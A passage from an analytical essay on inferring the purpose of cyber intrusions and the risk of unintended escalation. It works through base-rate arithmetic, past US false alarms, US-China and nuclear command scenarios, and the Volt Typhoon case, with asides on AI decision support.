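Even if every real attack left such a login, finding one would multiply the odds of an attack by only about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.57). The five-month gap should then have lowered those odds, because a saboteur with access rarely has a reason to wait that long before breaking one pump.

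Fusion software would run this kind of search much faster than a person, across thousands of utilities, and so would find more such pairs. It might also flag that the account belonged to a contractor and recommend calling him. But it could not find the explanation in the logs, because no log recorded that Mimlitz was on holiday.

The main failure was that the state centre reported a guess as a finding. The consequences were small. Federal staff spent a week on the case, and the water district's customers noticed nothing. Only one person is known to have broken into a utility because of the case, a hacker calling himself Pr0f who was annoyed that federal officials were playing the story down. The Washington Times (2011) reports that he posted pictures of himself logged on to the controls of a water utility in South Houston, Texas, to show how easy it was.

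### Burlington Electric

On 29 December 2016, the Obama administration announced sanctions on Russia for its hacking. The same day, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a report on a Russian operation they called Grizzly Steppe. The Kleinman Center's *The Utility Cyber Attack that Wasn’t, for Now* notes that federal officials also gave companies in sixteen sectors samples of Russian malware code and a list of internet addresses to check their networks for. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, ran the check and reported one laptop to the federal authorities on 30 December. By the end of the day, The Washington Post had published a story, citing unnamed officials, with a headline saying Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid.

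The laptop was not connected to the grid. According to the South China Morning Post's *Malware found on US energy company laptop*, the alert came when it contacted a suspicious address while its user was checking Yahoo email. The utility had added to the confusion by saying in its first statement, quoted by Rappler, that it had "detected the malware" on the machine. Investigators found malicious software there, but Fortune (2017) identifies it as Neutrino, a common program that criminals spread through online advertising and that probably had nothing to do with Grizzly Steppe. Officials had apparently talked to the Washington Post before the investigators had worked this out.

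The Washington Post corrected the story in two stages. Seven Days' *Morning Read* (2017) reports that an editor's note withdrew the claim about the grid after one day. The article still linked the malware to Grizzly Steppe, and its new headline, quoted by iMediaEthics' *U.S. Electric Grid not penetrated by Russian hackers, WashPost posts Editor's note*, still blamed a Russian operation for hacking the utility. The Post did not question whether Russia was involved at all until Monday night, three days after the first story. Burlington Electric's officials, who spent much of the holiday weekend on the matter, told Connecticut Public (2017) that the most sinister thing that happened was an employee trying to visit Yahoo's website.

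By then politicians had reacted with alarm, as Fortune (2016) described on the second day. The sanctions came a day before the Vermont story and were not a response to it, but they help explain why the story spread. People had just heard that Russia was attacking American institutions when reports of a Russian attack on the grid appeared.

This is the only one of the three cases in which a match against a list set off the alarm. The matching worked as intended, since the laptop had contacted a listed address. But a match is weak evidence of an intrusion if many innocent computers contact the same address, and people reading their email presumably did so all over the country. Checking more computers also produces more harmless matches. If 1,000 companies each check 1,000 machines, and one innocent machine in 100,000 has contacted a listed address, the search will produce ten harmless matches,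 and the first company to report one will look like the victim of an attack.

### Counting the innocent cases

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the Swedish computer scientist Stefan Axelsson shows that alarms are less reliable when intrusions are rare. He imagines a small office network that produces a million log records a day. If ten records make up an event, that is 100,000 events, of which perhaps two are intrusions. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless events. There will be about one false alarm a day, so about 66% of alarms will be real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, there will be about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms will be real.

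Catching more intrusions does little to raise the share of alarms that are correct. In Axelsson's first case, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% only lowers that share from 66% to 58%. The main limit is the false alarm rate, and Axelsson found that several detectors of the time had rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He also cited research in power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting a device long before half its alarms are false.

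Governments today face intrusion attempts on a much larger scale. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against the island's critical infrastructure in 2025, up from 1.23 million in 2023, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. The digital minister gave a separate figure for government networks of about 2.8 million a day in November 2026, according to Newtalk (2026).

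Very few of these are break-ins. The bureau did not say how many attempts succeeded, according to Focus Taiwan's *China launched 2.63 million daily cyberattacks against Taiwan in 2025* (2026), and about a fifth were floods of traffic meant to overload a service. The minister has said that a similar total may include scans, probes and blocked attempts, Yam News (2026) reports. But at this volume, even a low error rate would produce many false warnings. If software had labelled one attempt in 100,000 as preparation for attack, Taiwan would have had about 26 such warnings a day in 2025, or some 9,600 over the year, though no war followed.

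A fairer example starts with intrusions that have succeeded, since nobody would sensibly ask for a judgement of intent on every blocked scan. Suppose an agency examines 1,000 successful intrusions, and 5 belong to states that are preparing an attack. The others are spying, crime, pre-positioning for some distant war and so on. A classifier flags 90% of the attack preparations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, and they are generous to the classifier because intrusions with different aims look alike in their early stages. The right-hand column of the table uses the same classifier but assumes that 100 of the 1,000 intrusions are preparation for an attack.

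| | 5 in 1,000 prepare an attack | 100 in 1,000 prepare an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack preparations flagged (90%) | 4.5 | 90 |
| Other intrusions flagged (5%) | 49.75 | 45 |
| All flags | 54.25 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 8% | about 67% |

With the lower base rate, a flag is wrong eleven times out of twelve, even though the software catches 90% of attack preparations and is wrong about only 5% of everything else. A minister who hears those two percentages might well assume that a flag is nearly always right. Bayes' rule gives the same answers more directly. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, which turns odds of 5 to 995 into about 1 to 11, and odds of 100 to 900 into 2 to 1.

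### The same flag in a tense week

The two columns could describe the same intrusion on two different days. On Monday, the agency assumes that 5 in 1,000 intrusions are preparation for an attack, which gives a flagged login an 8% chance of being one of them. On Wednesday, the neighbouring state recalls its ambassador, and the agency raises its assumption to 100 in 1,000. The chance for the same login rises to 67%, although the intruder has done nothing since Monday and nobody has learned anything new about the login.

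It is reasonable to raise the base rate in a crisis, but it is hard to know by how much, because a crisis also gives every government more reason to spy. Suppose that tension increases attack preparations tenfold, from 5 to 50, and triples all other intrusions, from 995 to 2,985. Attack preparations then make up 1.6% of the total, and a flag is right about 23% of the time, which is well above 8% but far below 67%. An analyst who accounts for the increase in attack preparations but not the increase in spying will greatly overestimate the chance that a flag is right.

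Part of the apparent increase may come from the defenders, because agencies search harder in a tense week and find intrusions that began months ago. If the agency examines 2,000 old intrusions instead of the usual 1,000, it will get about 108 flags instead of 54, even if the adversary's behavior hasn't changed.

An analyst can also easily count the crisis twice, by raising the base rate because of the dispute and then treating the timing of the intrusion as further evidence. The dispute is what makes the timing look suspicious. During Solar Sunrise, the FBI told field offices in *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998) that the "scale and timing" of the break-ins had raised major concerns at the Pentagon. The timing would have been separate evidence only to the extent that the break-ins followed the course of the deployment more closely than chance would explain. AI decision support could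 hide this double counting. If a language model's input includes news as well as logs, its score may already reflect the crisis, and an analyst who then raises the score because of the crisis counts it again.

Some of the cyberattacks on Taiwan in 2025 coincided with Chinese military drills, according to BusinessWorld's *Chinese cyberattacks on Taiwan infrastructure averaged 2.6 million a day in 2025*. The attacks peaked around the anniversary of President Lai Ching-te's inauguration in May and rose again in November, when his vice-president visited Europe. Increases on such dates are decent evidence of political direction from Beijing, but anyone who took them as a sign of coming war that year would have been misled.

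*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations are mostly a safety valve in calm periods, because they give leaders a less threatening option than ordinary weapons, but that an acute crisis brings more opportunities for misperception and miscalculation. The arithmetic above suggests one reason. Staff who have spent a quiet year learning that eleven out of twelve flags are false may, within days, be asked to treat the next one as more likely true than not, with no way to check the new base rate.

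Ignoring the alarms would not work either, since a few of them will be real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that for company networks, acting on every signal costs too much and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules that include a waiting time. Waiting would have suited all three of the American cases, because the decisive facts emerged within three days in Vermont, thirteen days in Illinois and about three and a half weeks in Solar Sunrise. But the minister in the port case hears on Friday that the cranes may stop on Saturday, and so has only one day.

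## Spying on military networks during a crisis between the United States and China

In a crisis between the United States and China, officials might have to judge an intrusion as quickly as the minister in the port case, possibly in a network that carries orders to missile units. No government has publicly described discovering such an intrusion, so scholars work from theory, military writings and wargames. They mostly ask how leaders would infer the intruder's purpose and respond. AI is a small but growing part of this literature.

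### Why each side breaks in early

One of the three premises of Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma is that attackers have to start early, because they need to tailor a cyber weapon to its target from inside the network. Michael Rogers, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said that other states intrude to "generate options and capabilities for themselves".

Another premise is that defenders also gain from breaking into other people's networks. When the NSA broke into the Chinese operators' computers, for example, it learned their past victims, future targets and tools. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, said that a cyber operation is "very easy to defend against" for anyone who knows much about it.

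Buchanan argues that every intrusion into an important network threatens its owner, whatever the motive. The hackers who erased data at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than an intruder gathering intelligence for defense would have. Even if a government correctly concludes that an intruder is only gathering such intelligence, the intruder could start deleting files at any time.

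If all this is right, two states that both want peace will break into each other's networks and alarm each other. AI decision support could only partly help, because even software that always identified an intruder's current purpose could not predict what it would be next week.

There is good evidence that attackers need to prepare early. Stuxnet, the code that damaged Iranian centrifuges, followed months or years of reconnaissance, and the hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had also spent a long time in the networks. It is less clear that attackers generally have the advantage. In Nye, Kollars and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-6* (2018), a discussion of Buchanan's book, Rebecca Slayton argues that the balance between offence and defence depends on who the two adversaries are. A state that can limit what intruders do has less to fear when it finds them.

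### What American and Chinese experts think

Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, apply the argument to a crisis between the United States and China. They chose this pair because, if intrusions can push states into using force, these two should be among the most likely to do so. In such a crisis, two military aircraft might collide, and both governments would search their networks harder than usual. One government might then find an intruder in a regional command network, perhaps one who has been there for years. Its leaders would want to work out the intruder's purpose and clean the network before deciding anything, but they might not have time. Buchanan and Cunningham distinguish four possible outcomes.

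| How leaders see the intrusion | Their other reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A serious threat | Not strong enough to hold them back | They use force, although the intruder did not expect it (inadvertent escalation) |
| A tolerable threat | Favour fighting | They use force, with the intrusion as one reason among several |
| A minor threat | Make little difference | They do not use force |
| A serious threat | Favour restraint | They do not use force |

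Leaders could reach the first outcome for several reasons. They may fear losing the use of their forces if they wait. The crisis has already made them suspicious, so they may assume the worst about the intruder, and anger at being surprised may make them more willing to take risks. Specialists who know that such intrusions are routine may also be absent when senior officials meet. In 1998 and 1999, Russian hackers broke into unclassified American networks in an operation known as Moonlight Maze. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told congressional committees that the United States was "in the middle of a cyber war". An AI-written briefing could make this problem better or worse, depending on whether it includes information on how common such intrusions are.

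American officials seem to have recognised the risk and then become more confident that they could manage it. A secret directive President Obama signed in 2012 required his approval for any cyber operation, whether spying or attack, that was "reasonably likely to result in significant consequences". In 2018, the Trump administration gave the Pentagon more freedom to act without consulting other departments. US Cyber Command argued that its more aggressive operations would not provoke retaliation above the threshold of armed conflict.

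There is less Chinese evidence, and it is older. A 2013 book on strategy from the Academy of Military Science, a research institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), says that spying and attack work on the same technical principles, and that an operator can turn one into the other by pressing a key. It also says that cyber reconnaissance is unlikely to start a crisis or a war, but does not reconcile the two claims. Liu Yangyue, of China's National University of Defense Technology, argues that states under cyber attack do not inevitably assume the worst. He worries more about mistaken attribution, and cites Solar Sunrise as the kind of incident that could set off an unintended crisis.

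Buchanan and Cunningham found no sign that the PLA had procedures to keep its spying from being mistaken for preparation for attack. This is weak evidence that it had none, since China does not officially acknowledge having an offensive cyber force. They conclude that the risk of inadvertent escalation "cannot be dismissed", but admit that their evidence could also fit the view that intrusions are too minor to cause a war. In 2020 the two governments had a general defence hotline but none for cyber incidents. If either had called about an intrusion, the people on the line would probably not have been cyber specialists.

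American and Chinese experts reached a similar view in Perkovich, Levite and colleagues' *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), a three-year joint study of cyber threats to nuclear command systems. According to the South China Morning Post, it found that both sides underestimated the danger and lacked an effective way to handle it. The two studies are not fully independent, because Buchanan and Cunningham cite an earlier article by Ariel Levite and Lyu Jinghua, who both worked on the joint study. In that article, published in a Chinese military journal, they warned that each side might misread the other's spying.

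### Networks that also serve nuclear forces

The most dangerous networks to spy on may be those that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, calls this overlap entanglement. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he argues that non-nuclear attacks on shared command, communication and warning systems could start an unintended nuclear war. A state might attack such a system only to win a conventional battle, but its rival might think the attack is meant to disable its nuclear weapons.

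*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) extends the argument to spying, which can happen without any fighting. During a crisis, each state has good reason to watch the other's nuclear forces, if only to check that the other isn't preparing to use them. Suppose American operators break into a Chinese command network to do this, and Chinese defenders find them. Even if the defenders are sure that the Americans are only spying, the stolen data might reveal where China's mobile missiles are and so help the United States destroy them. A government that finds an intruder in its command network also knows that at least some of its defences have failed, whereas it rarely learns whether a spy satellite has seen through its camouflage.

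The defenders may also be unable to establish that the Americans are only spying. Analysing malware takes time, and leaders may decide before the analysts finish. AI could speed up the analysis considerably, but even if it showed within minutes that the code could only copy files, the intruder could still send destructive code through the same opening.

Chinese and American leaders would probably fear different things from an intrusion. Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, note that the United States has thousands more nuclear weapons than China and has never accepted mutual vulnerability as the basis of the relationship. Chinese leaders might therefore see an intrusion as part of a plan to disarm them. American leaders are less afraid of losing their whole arsenal, but they might think that China was interfering with their early-warning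 system to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning". American policy at the time he wrote explicitly left open a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on such systems.

A state could make this mistake even when nobody has broken in. If it believes its rival can hide perfectly, finding no trace of an intruder will not reassure it. A part that fails from old age may then look like sabotage, and operators who would otherwise take the blame have a reason to suspect hackers. Even without a nuclear crisis, investigators in Illinois made a similar mistake when they blamed hackers for a burnt-out water pump.

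A rival has strong reasons to spy on military networks in a crisis even if it does not plan to attack, which makes an intrusion weaker evidence of a coming attack. Suppose a rival would be in the network 90% of the time if it was about to attack, and 60% of the time if it was worried but not planning to attack. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so an analyst who had put the chance of an attack at 5% should raise it to about 7% after finding the intrusion. A wrong guess would have far worse consequences than at a port, but that does not make the intrusion stronger evidence.

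### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A government might respond with force even if it thought an attack fairly unlikely, because it also has to consider what the other side fears. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Acton cites as the classic discussion. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same thing.

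A simple model shows how an intrusion could make this worse. Suppose that peace costs a state nothing, a war that it starts costs 50, and a war that its rival starts costs 60. Let p be the probability that the rival is about to strike. Waiting has an expected cost of 60p, so striking first looks better only if

60p > 50, or p > 83%

Now the state finds that its rival could cut off its command network at the start of a war. Being struck first would then cost 100, and the threshold falls:

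100p > 50, or p > 50%

Discovering an intrusion may therefore raise a state's estimate of the probability that its adversary will attack, and also lower the probability at which striking first looks better than waiting.

If the rival learns that its operators have been caught, it may realise that the state that found them now has more reason to strike, and put its own forces on alert as a precaution. The other state sees the alert and again raises its estimate of the likelihood of attack. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* describes this kind of process as positive feedback, in which movement in one direction leads to further movement in that direction. In a stable system, a move in one direction would produce pressure in the other.

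The model's result depends heavily on how much worse it is to strike second than to strike first. If both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, war would be a catastrophe whoever struck first, and the threshold is close to 100%. An intrusion may also make a state doubt that its own first strike would work. If this raises the harm from a war it starts from 50 to 90, the threshold rises to 90%, which is higher than before anyone found the intruder. Theory alone cannot show which effect would be stronger.

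### What 115 teams did in a wargame

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested the question on people by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, most with four to six members. About 71% of the players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour incited an uprising in a contested region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second, it had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

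The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. The first group had an exploit, a way into the neighbour's nuclear command network that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. The second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third had an exploit and was also vulnerable to one, and the fourth, a control group, had no exploit and no such vulnerability.

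| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, although they should have been the most likely to do so if fear of being disarmed led to early nuclear use. Many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. Some doubted that their own weapons would work, as in the version of the model where the threshold rises. Players in general were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and one reported having been "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use them.

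The teams with an exploit behaved more aggressively. In the second scenario, 82% of those with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those with both. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players thought a hidden cyber attack was less escalatory than an air strike. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's ability to use its nuclear weapons, 39 relied on the exploit, often together with conventional strikes. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own cyber weapons is a greater danger than fear of the other side's.

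The vulnerability of their command networks still led some teams to let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that the neighbour could not prevent retaliation by cutting the network. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour attacked only the command network. Under that order, an officer who mistook spying for an attack could have started a nuclear war.

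The game is good evidence of how people react to a known weakness, but it left out much of the problem that Buchanan and Acton describe. The researchers told the vulnerable teams what the neighbour could do to their network, so nobody had to find an intruder and guess its purpose. No live opponent responded to the teams' moves, so fear on one side could not increase fear on the other. The groups were also small, averaging fewer than 30 teams, so 21% is only about half a dozen teams. Other researchers have since given similar decisions to language models, which may not show the players' reluctance.

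### The case that intrusions rarely escalate

Many scholars of cyber conflict think the danger is exaggerated. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews studies of past incidents, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, and reports that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. In some cases they seem to calm crises.

One explanation, from Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, is that cyber operations are poor tools of escalation. A leader who wants to retaliate immediately may lack prepared access to the right network. Using existing access may reveal it to the victim, who can then close it. The effects of cyber operations are also hard to predict and usually limited, so the victim has little reason to respond with conventional military force.

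Joshua Rovner regards most cyber conflict as a contest between intelligence services. Defense Priorities' *Understanding and countering cyber threats* draws on his work and describes the usual hostile activity as espionage and subversion, which states often use in place of armed conflict. If nearly all intrusions are part of a permanent intelligence contest, an analyst who finds one during a crisis should start from that base rate and assume that it is too.

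Jon Lindsay argues that states hold back by tacit agreement. As Nye and colleagues summarise his view, leaders may find cyber operations too provocative early in a crisis and less useful than ordinary weapons later. Both sides want to avoid a war, and cyberspace lets them compete without one. Lindsay adds that "awareness of the cybersecurity dilemma may help to disarm it". Nina Kollars suggests that doubt about who an intruder works for also encourages restraint. Some Chinese hackers worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening, so a government may hesitate to attack another state over an intrusion that may have been private work.

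These arguments are strongest in peacetime, and calm in peacetime is little evidence of how a crisis would go. For this reason, the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) uses a strict definition from US military doctrine, under which a crisis is serious enough for the president to consider committing forces. Buchanan and Cunningham knew of no military crisis between the United States and China since both had developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Even a few calm crises would not be very reassuring. If the true risk of escalation were 45% per crisis, five crises in a row would still pass without escalation about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 5%).

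Past restraint may also have had little to do with cyber operations. For most of this period, China would have been at a serious disadvantage in a conventional war with the United States, so it had good reason to tolerate intrusions. That reason weakens as the Chinese armed forces catch up.

The sceptics themselves make an exception for nuclear command systems. In their later book, *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan argue that secrecy usually gives leaders room to avoid escalation, but that these systems are different. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, a paper for the Nautilus Institute, Lindsay points out that states have reason to break into them for intelligence in peacetime and for attack in war. Lindsay also warns that such operations could confuse decision-makers in a nuclear crisis, though getting in remotely would be very hard. The sceptics are probably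 right about intrusions into a shipyard or a ministry's email, but both sides have much less evidence about an intrusion into a missile command during a crisis.

### When the warning system is the target

AI may give states more reasons to break into military networks. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman (2021) starts from a weakness of machine learning systems, which learn patterns from data. Small changes to the input can fool them completely. In one experiment, researchers altered a picture of a turtle so slightly that a person would barely notice, and the system identified it as a rifle. Developers cannot simply patch this kind of flaw, and retraining a system to resist one trick may leave it open to another.

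An attacker who wants to get past a machine-learning defence needs to know how that particular system fails. The best way to find out may be to break in while its developers are still building it, long before any attack. The defender needs to know which trick the attacker has prepared, and may have to break into the attacker's network to find out. Machine learning therefore gives both sides more reason to intrude early. It also makes each intrusion more alarming to the victim, because an intruder who has only studied the system may have learned how to deceive it.

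Hoffman presents this as a possible worst case. It assumes that machine learning becomes central to the defence of important networks and that its weaknesses persist. The first assumption looks more plausible than it did in 2021, given the AI tools that US Army Cyber Command now uses. It is still uncertain whether states will spy on each other's models for these reasons, although they have spied on most other kinds of weapon.

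Similar reasoning applies to software that warns of attack. In the Cold War, early warning relied on a few satellites used mostly for that purpose. Schneider describes how modern forces use many more sensors, for both nuclear and conventional purposes, and send the data to a few centres where AI helps combine it. Losing one sensor now matters less because the software can compensate. But the centres have become valuable targets, and an attack on one of them in a conventional war could also leave a state unable to detect a nuclear strike. In the Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023, Schneider and the US Naval War College later tested how the structure of early-warning networks affects nuclear stability.

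An attacker could cut a centre's electricity or communications, but the owner would notice and probably has backups. Schneider considers false data more dangerous. Fooling the whole system through one sensor is hard, because the software can compare that sensor's data with data from the others and discard what does not fit. But an intruder inside the centre can alter the result after the comparison. Operators who do not understand how the software works might then stop trusting any of it. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the spread of AI analysis makes corrupting data a military strategy in its own right. They report that the United States has used its Maven system for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that China, Russia and Israel are also adopting AI decision support.

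Suppose that American analysts find Chinese code in such a centre during a dispute over Taiwan. Normally they would check whether the satellites and radars showed any sign of an attack. Officers dismissed the false missile alarms of 1980 this way, and in the earlier illustration, two independent sensors that detected nothing cut the odds of a raid by a factor of about 10,000. But the analysts now see both sensors' readings through software that an intruder may control. If there is a one in ten chance that an attacker could hide a raid on both displays, the displays would show nothing in at least 10% of real raids, so clear displays would cut the odds only by a factor of about ten. The analysts can recover the rest of the reduction by telephoning the radar stations directly, if those lines still work and the stations can still read their own instruments.

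The analysts would also have to consider why a peaceful rival might have broken in. Governments have a legitimate interest in knowing whether another state's software wrongly predicts that they are about to attack. In 1983, access to the KGB's VRYAN program might have shown American analysts how much Moscow feared a surprise attack, a fear they underestimated in their assessments the next year. But if the KGB had detected the intrusion, it might well have concluded that the United States was trying to stop it from seeing a strike coming.

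## Volt Typhoon: an intrusion judged to be preparation for attack

American officials have had to judge the purpose of a real Chinese intrusion, though not yet during a military crisis. Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who have spent years inside the networks of American water, power, transport and telecommunications companies. The US government thinks they are there so that China could disrupt those services in a major crisis or war. The government has described only pre-positioning, though commentators often shorten this to "preparing an attack". The case is mainly relevant to two steps in the chain, inference of intent and statement of confidence. Nothing public suggests that AI decision support was involved in either.

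### From Guam to Silent Train

Microsoft (2023) made the group public in May 2023. It had been active since mid-2021 in Guam, an American island in the western Pacific with large military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. The hackers got in through internet-facing Fortinet security devices, extracted the credentials of an account each device used, and tried them on other machines. After that they rarely needed malware. They typed commands into administrative tools already on the machines, which security specialists call living off the land. They also sent their traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices. Defenders mostly saw valid logins from odd addresses, much as the agency did in the port case.

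In the winter of 2023–24, American authorities disrupted one of the group's networks of hijacked routers, the KV-botnet. According to Fortune (2024), the FBI said this was only part of the operation and did not say how much damage it had done. The botnet later re-emerged, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*. The group had also begun to build chains of hijacked devices that were harder to find. Researchers at Lumen, an American telecommunications company, first saw these chains in regular use in November 2023, according to its report *Silent Train* (2026). The hackers use each chain to reach a single target, then wipe their traces and discard it. Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026) reports that they can build a new chain in less than two minutes and that their sessions last about four hours on average.

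Over three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telephone companies, defence contractors, satellite communications providers, universities with military ties, and water and rail operators. Unnamed sources said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities, according to *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

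### Why analysts ruled out ordinary spying

The most detailed official argument about the group's purpose is in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and several allied agencies. The agencies concluded that the group's choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit traditional espionage.

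A water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want. Some victims were small, poorly secured organisations that mattered only because they served larger organisations or important places. Once the hackers had working accounts, they did little except study the network and refresh their passwords. At one victim they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years, and at another they copied it twice in nine months. Some footholds had lasted at least five years, so the earliest dated from the beginning of 2019 or before, well ahead of Microsoft's starting date. CISA inferred that the hackers' aim was lasting access "rather than immediate exploitation".

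They also tried to reach the control systems that run physical equipment, testing manufacturers' default passwords on them. In one confirmed case they got into a control system from which they could move to a second. Such access could let them overheat a server room or interfere with water and energy controls.

The interest in control systems is the strongest evidence of preparation for attack, just as an intruder in a crane controller is more suspicious than one in a port's email. Persistence is weaker evidence, because spies also stay for years. It is also not independent of the hackers' inactivity, since anyone who is only maintaining access will stay a long time and do very little.

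The claim that the group was not spying looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Microsoft had already said that the hackers seemed to intend espionage as well. CISA cited industry reports that the group took no data out of the networks except credentials. But Michael Horka, who led Lumen's research, told Zetter (*Silent Train*, 2026) that his team had seen the hackers take documents about military operations and network structure. He thinks the group is both spying and pre-positioning. The defence contractors and military universities on Lumen's list would be obvious targets for spies.

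This does not undermine the finding of pre-positioning, since one group can do both, even inside the same company. But if software has to give each intruder a single label, either label will leave out something important.

Lumen also infers the group's purpose from where its victims were concentrated, which was Hawaii, California and Texas. All three states have major bases and communications links that support American operations in the Pacific. Hawaii is the strongest evidence because it is a small state that hosts the US military's Pacific headquarters. California and Texas are the two most populous states, so almost any hacking group would probably have many victims there. Horka told Kapko that Lumen had not observed all of the group's activity.

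### What the confidence levels covered

Between May 2023 and February 2024, the stated confidence went from moderate to high.

| Date and source | Judgement about purpose | Wording | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Microsoft | Developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in future crises | "moderate confidence" | Stealthy access and stolen credentials in Guam and elsewhere |
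| February 2024, CISA and partners | Pre-positioning on office networks in order to reach and disrupt industrial controls | "high confidence" | Investigations at victims, five-year footholds, entry into a control system |
| October 2026, Lumen | Keeping access to systems that the armed forces and civilians would need in a Pacific crisis | "indicates" | Three years of tracking the hackers' network, hundreds of victims |

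The new evidence in 2024 came largely from the American agencies' investigations at the victim organizations. Microsoft acknowledged that it had seen less. The governments' first advisory, published the same day as Microsoft's report, seems to have mainly described the group's methods. Fox Business' *China state-sponsored actor carries out 'attack' on US critical infrastructure, Microsoft says* quotes the advisory's warning that the group "could apply the same techniques" in other sectors.

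The two confidence levels also apply to different claims. Microsoft was writing about communications across the Pacific, and CISA about industrial controls in several sectors, so the difference in confidence does not mean that analysts had become surer of the same judgement.

In American intelligence writing, confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, while words such as "likely" express its probability. CISA had high confidence that the hackers were pre-positioning, but said only that the agencies were "concerned about the potential" for China to use the access. A language model or a tired official summarising these statements could easily merge them and tell a president that there was high confidence China would disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis. This error would do the most harm once a crisis had started.

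People have already made smaller mistakes of this kind. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) gives Microsoft's confidence as "medium" when Microsoft wrote "moderate", which is a harmless change. It also says that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, linked Volt Typhoon to "the defining threat of our generation". In the testimony Fortune quotes, Wray used those words about the Chinese Communist Party's whole assault on American national and economic security.

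Outsiders could not check much of this for several years. Zetter notes that officials and researchers had called the group extremely sophisticated while publishing little evidence. Lumen's report adds evidence, but it is not fully independent support for the government's view, because the company had worked with American agencies on the group since the KV-botnet.

### An option, a threat or an imminent strike

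If China has pre-positioned itself in American infrastructure, there are still three ways to read its purpose. China may want the option of slowing American forces and unsettling the public in a future war. It may be sending a signal to deter Washington from defending Taiwan. Or it may be preparing to strike soon.

Nearly all the evidence fits the explanation that Volt Typhoon was keeping its access as an option for a future war. This explains the years of waiting, the interest in control systems and the concentration on places that matter in the Pacific. The agencies' advisory also describes the intrusion this way.

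The hackers' secrecy is harder to explain if the access is meant as a deterrent signal. A threat works only if the other side knows about it, but this group deletes logs and discards its equipment after one use. China might still want Washington to know that it has access in general while hiding each foothold, because the Americans would close any they found. China may also have begun to treat the access as a threat only after Microsoft exposed it. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, a Council on Foreign Relations report of September 2026, think that China wants both leverage in peacetime and havoc in war. Network logs alone probably cannot show China's purpose, since a foothold kept as a threat would look the same as one kept for use.

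Little evidence suggests that a strike is coming soon. Microsoft, CISA and Lumen all write about future crises, and no public report describes Volt Typhoon disrupting anything. Because the intruders keep their access for a long time, finding one intrusion is also a poor guide to when an attack might come. Even if China were certain to use a foothold for an attack after holding it for exactly five years, an investigator who found it on a random day in that period would have a 1 in 60 chance, or less than 2%, of being in the last month before the attack.

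The discovery would be more worrying during a confrontation over Taiwan, even if the hackers were behaving as before, because a state that keeps an option for war is most likely to use it then.

### Denials and a hint in Geneva

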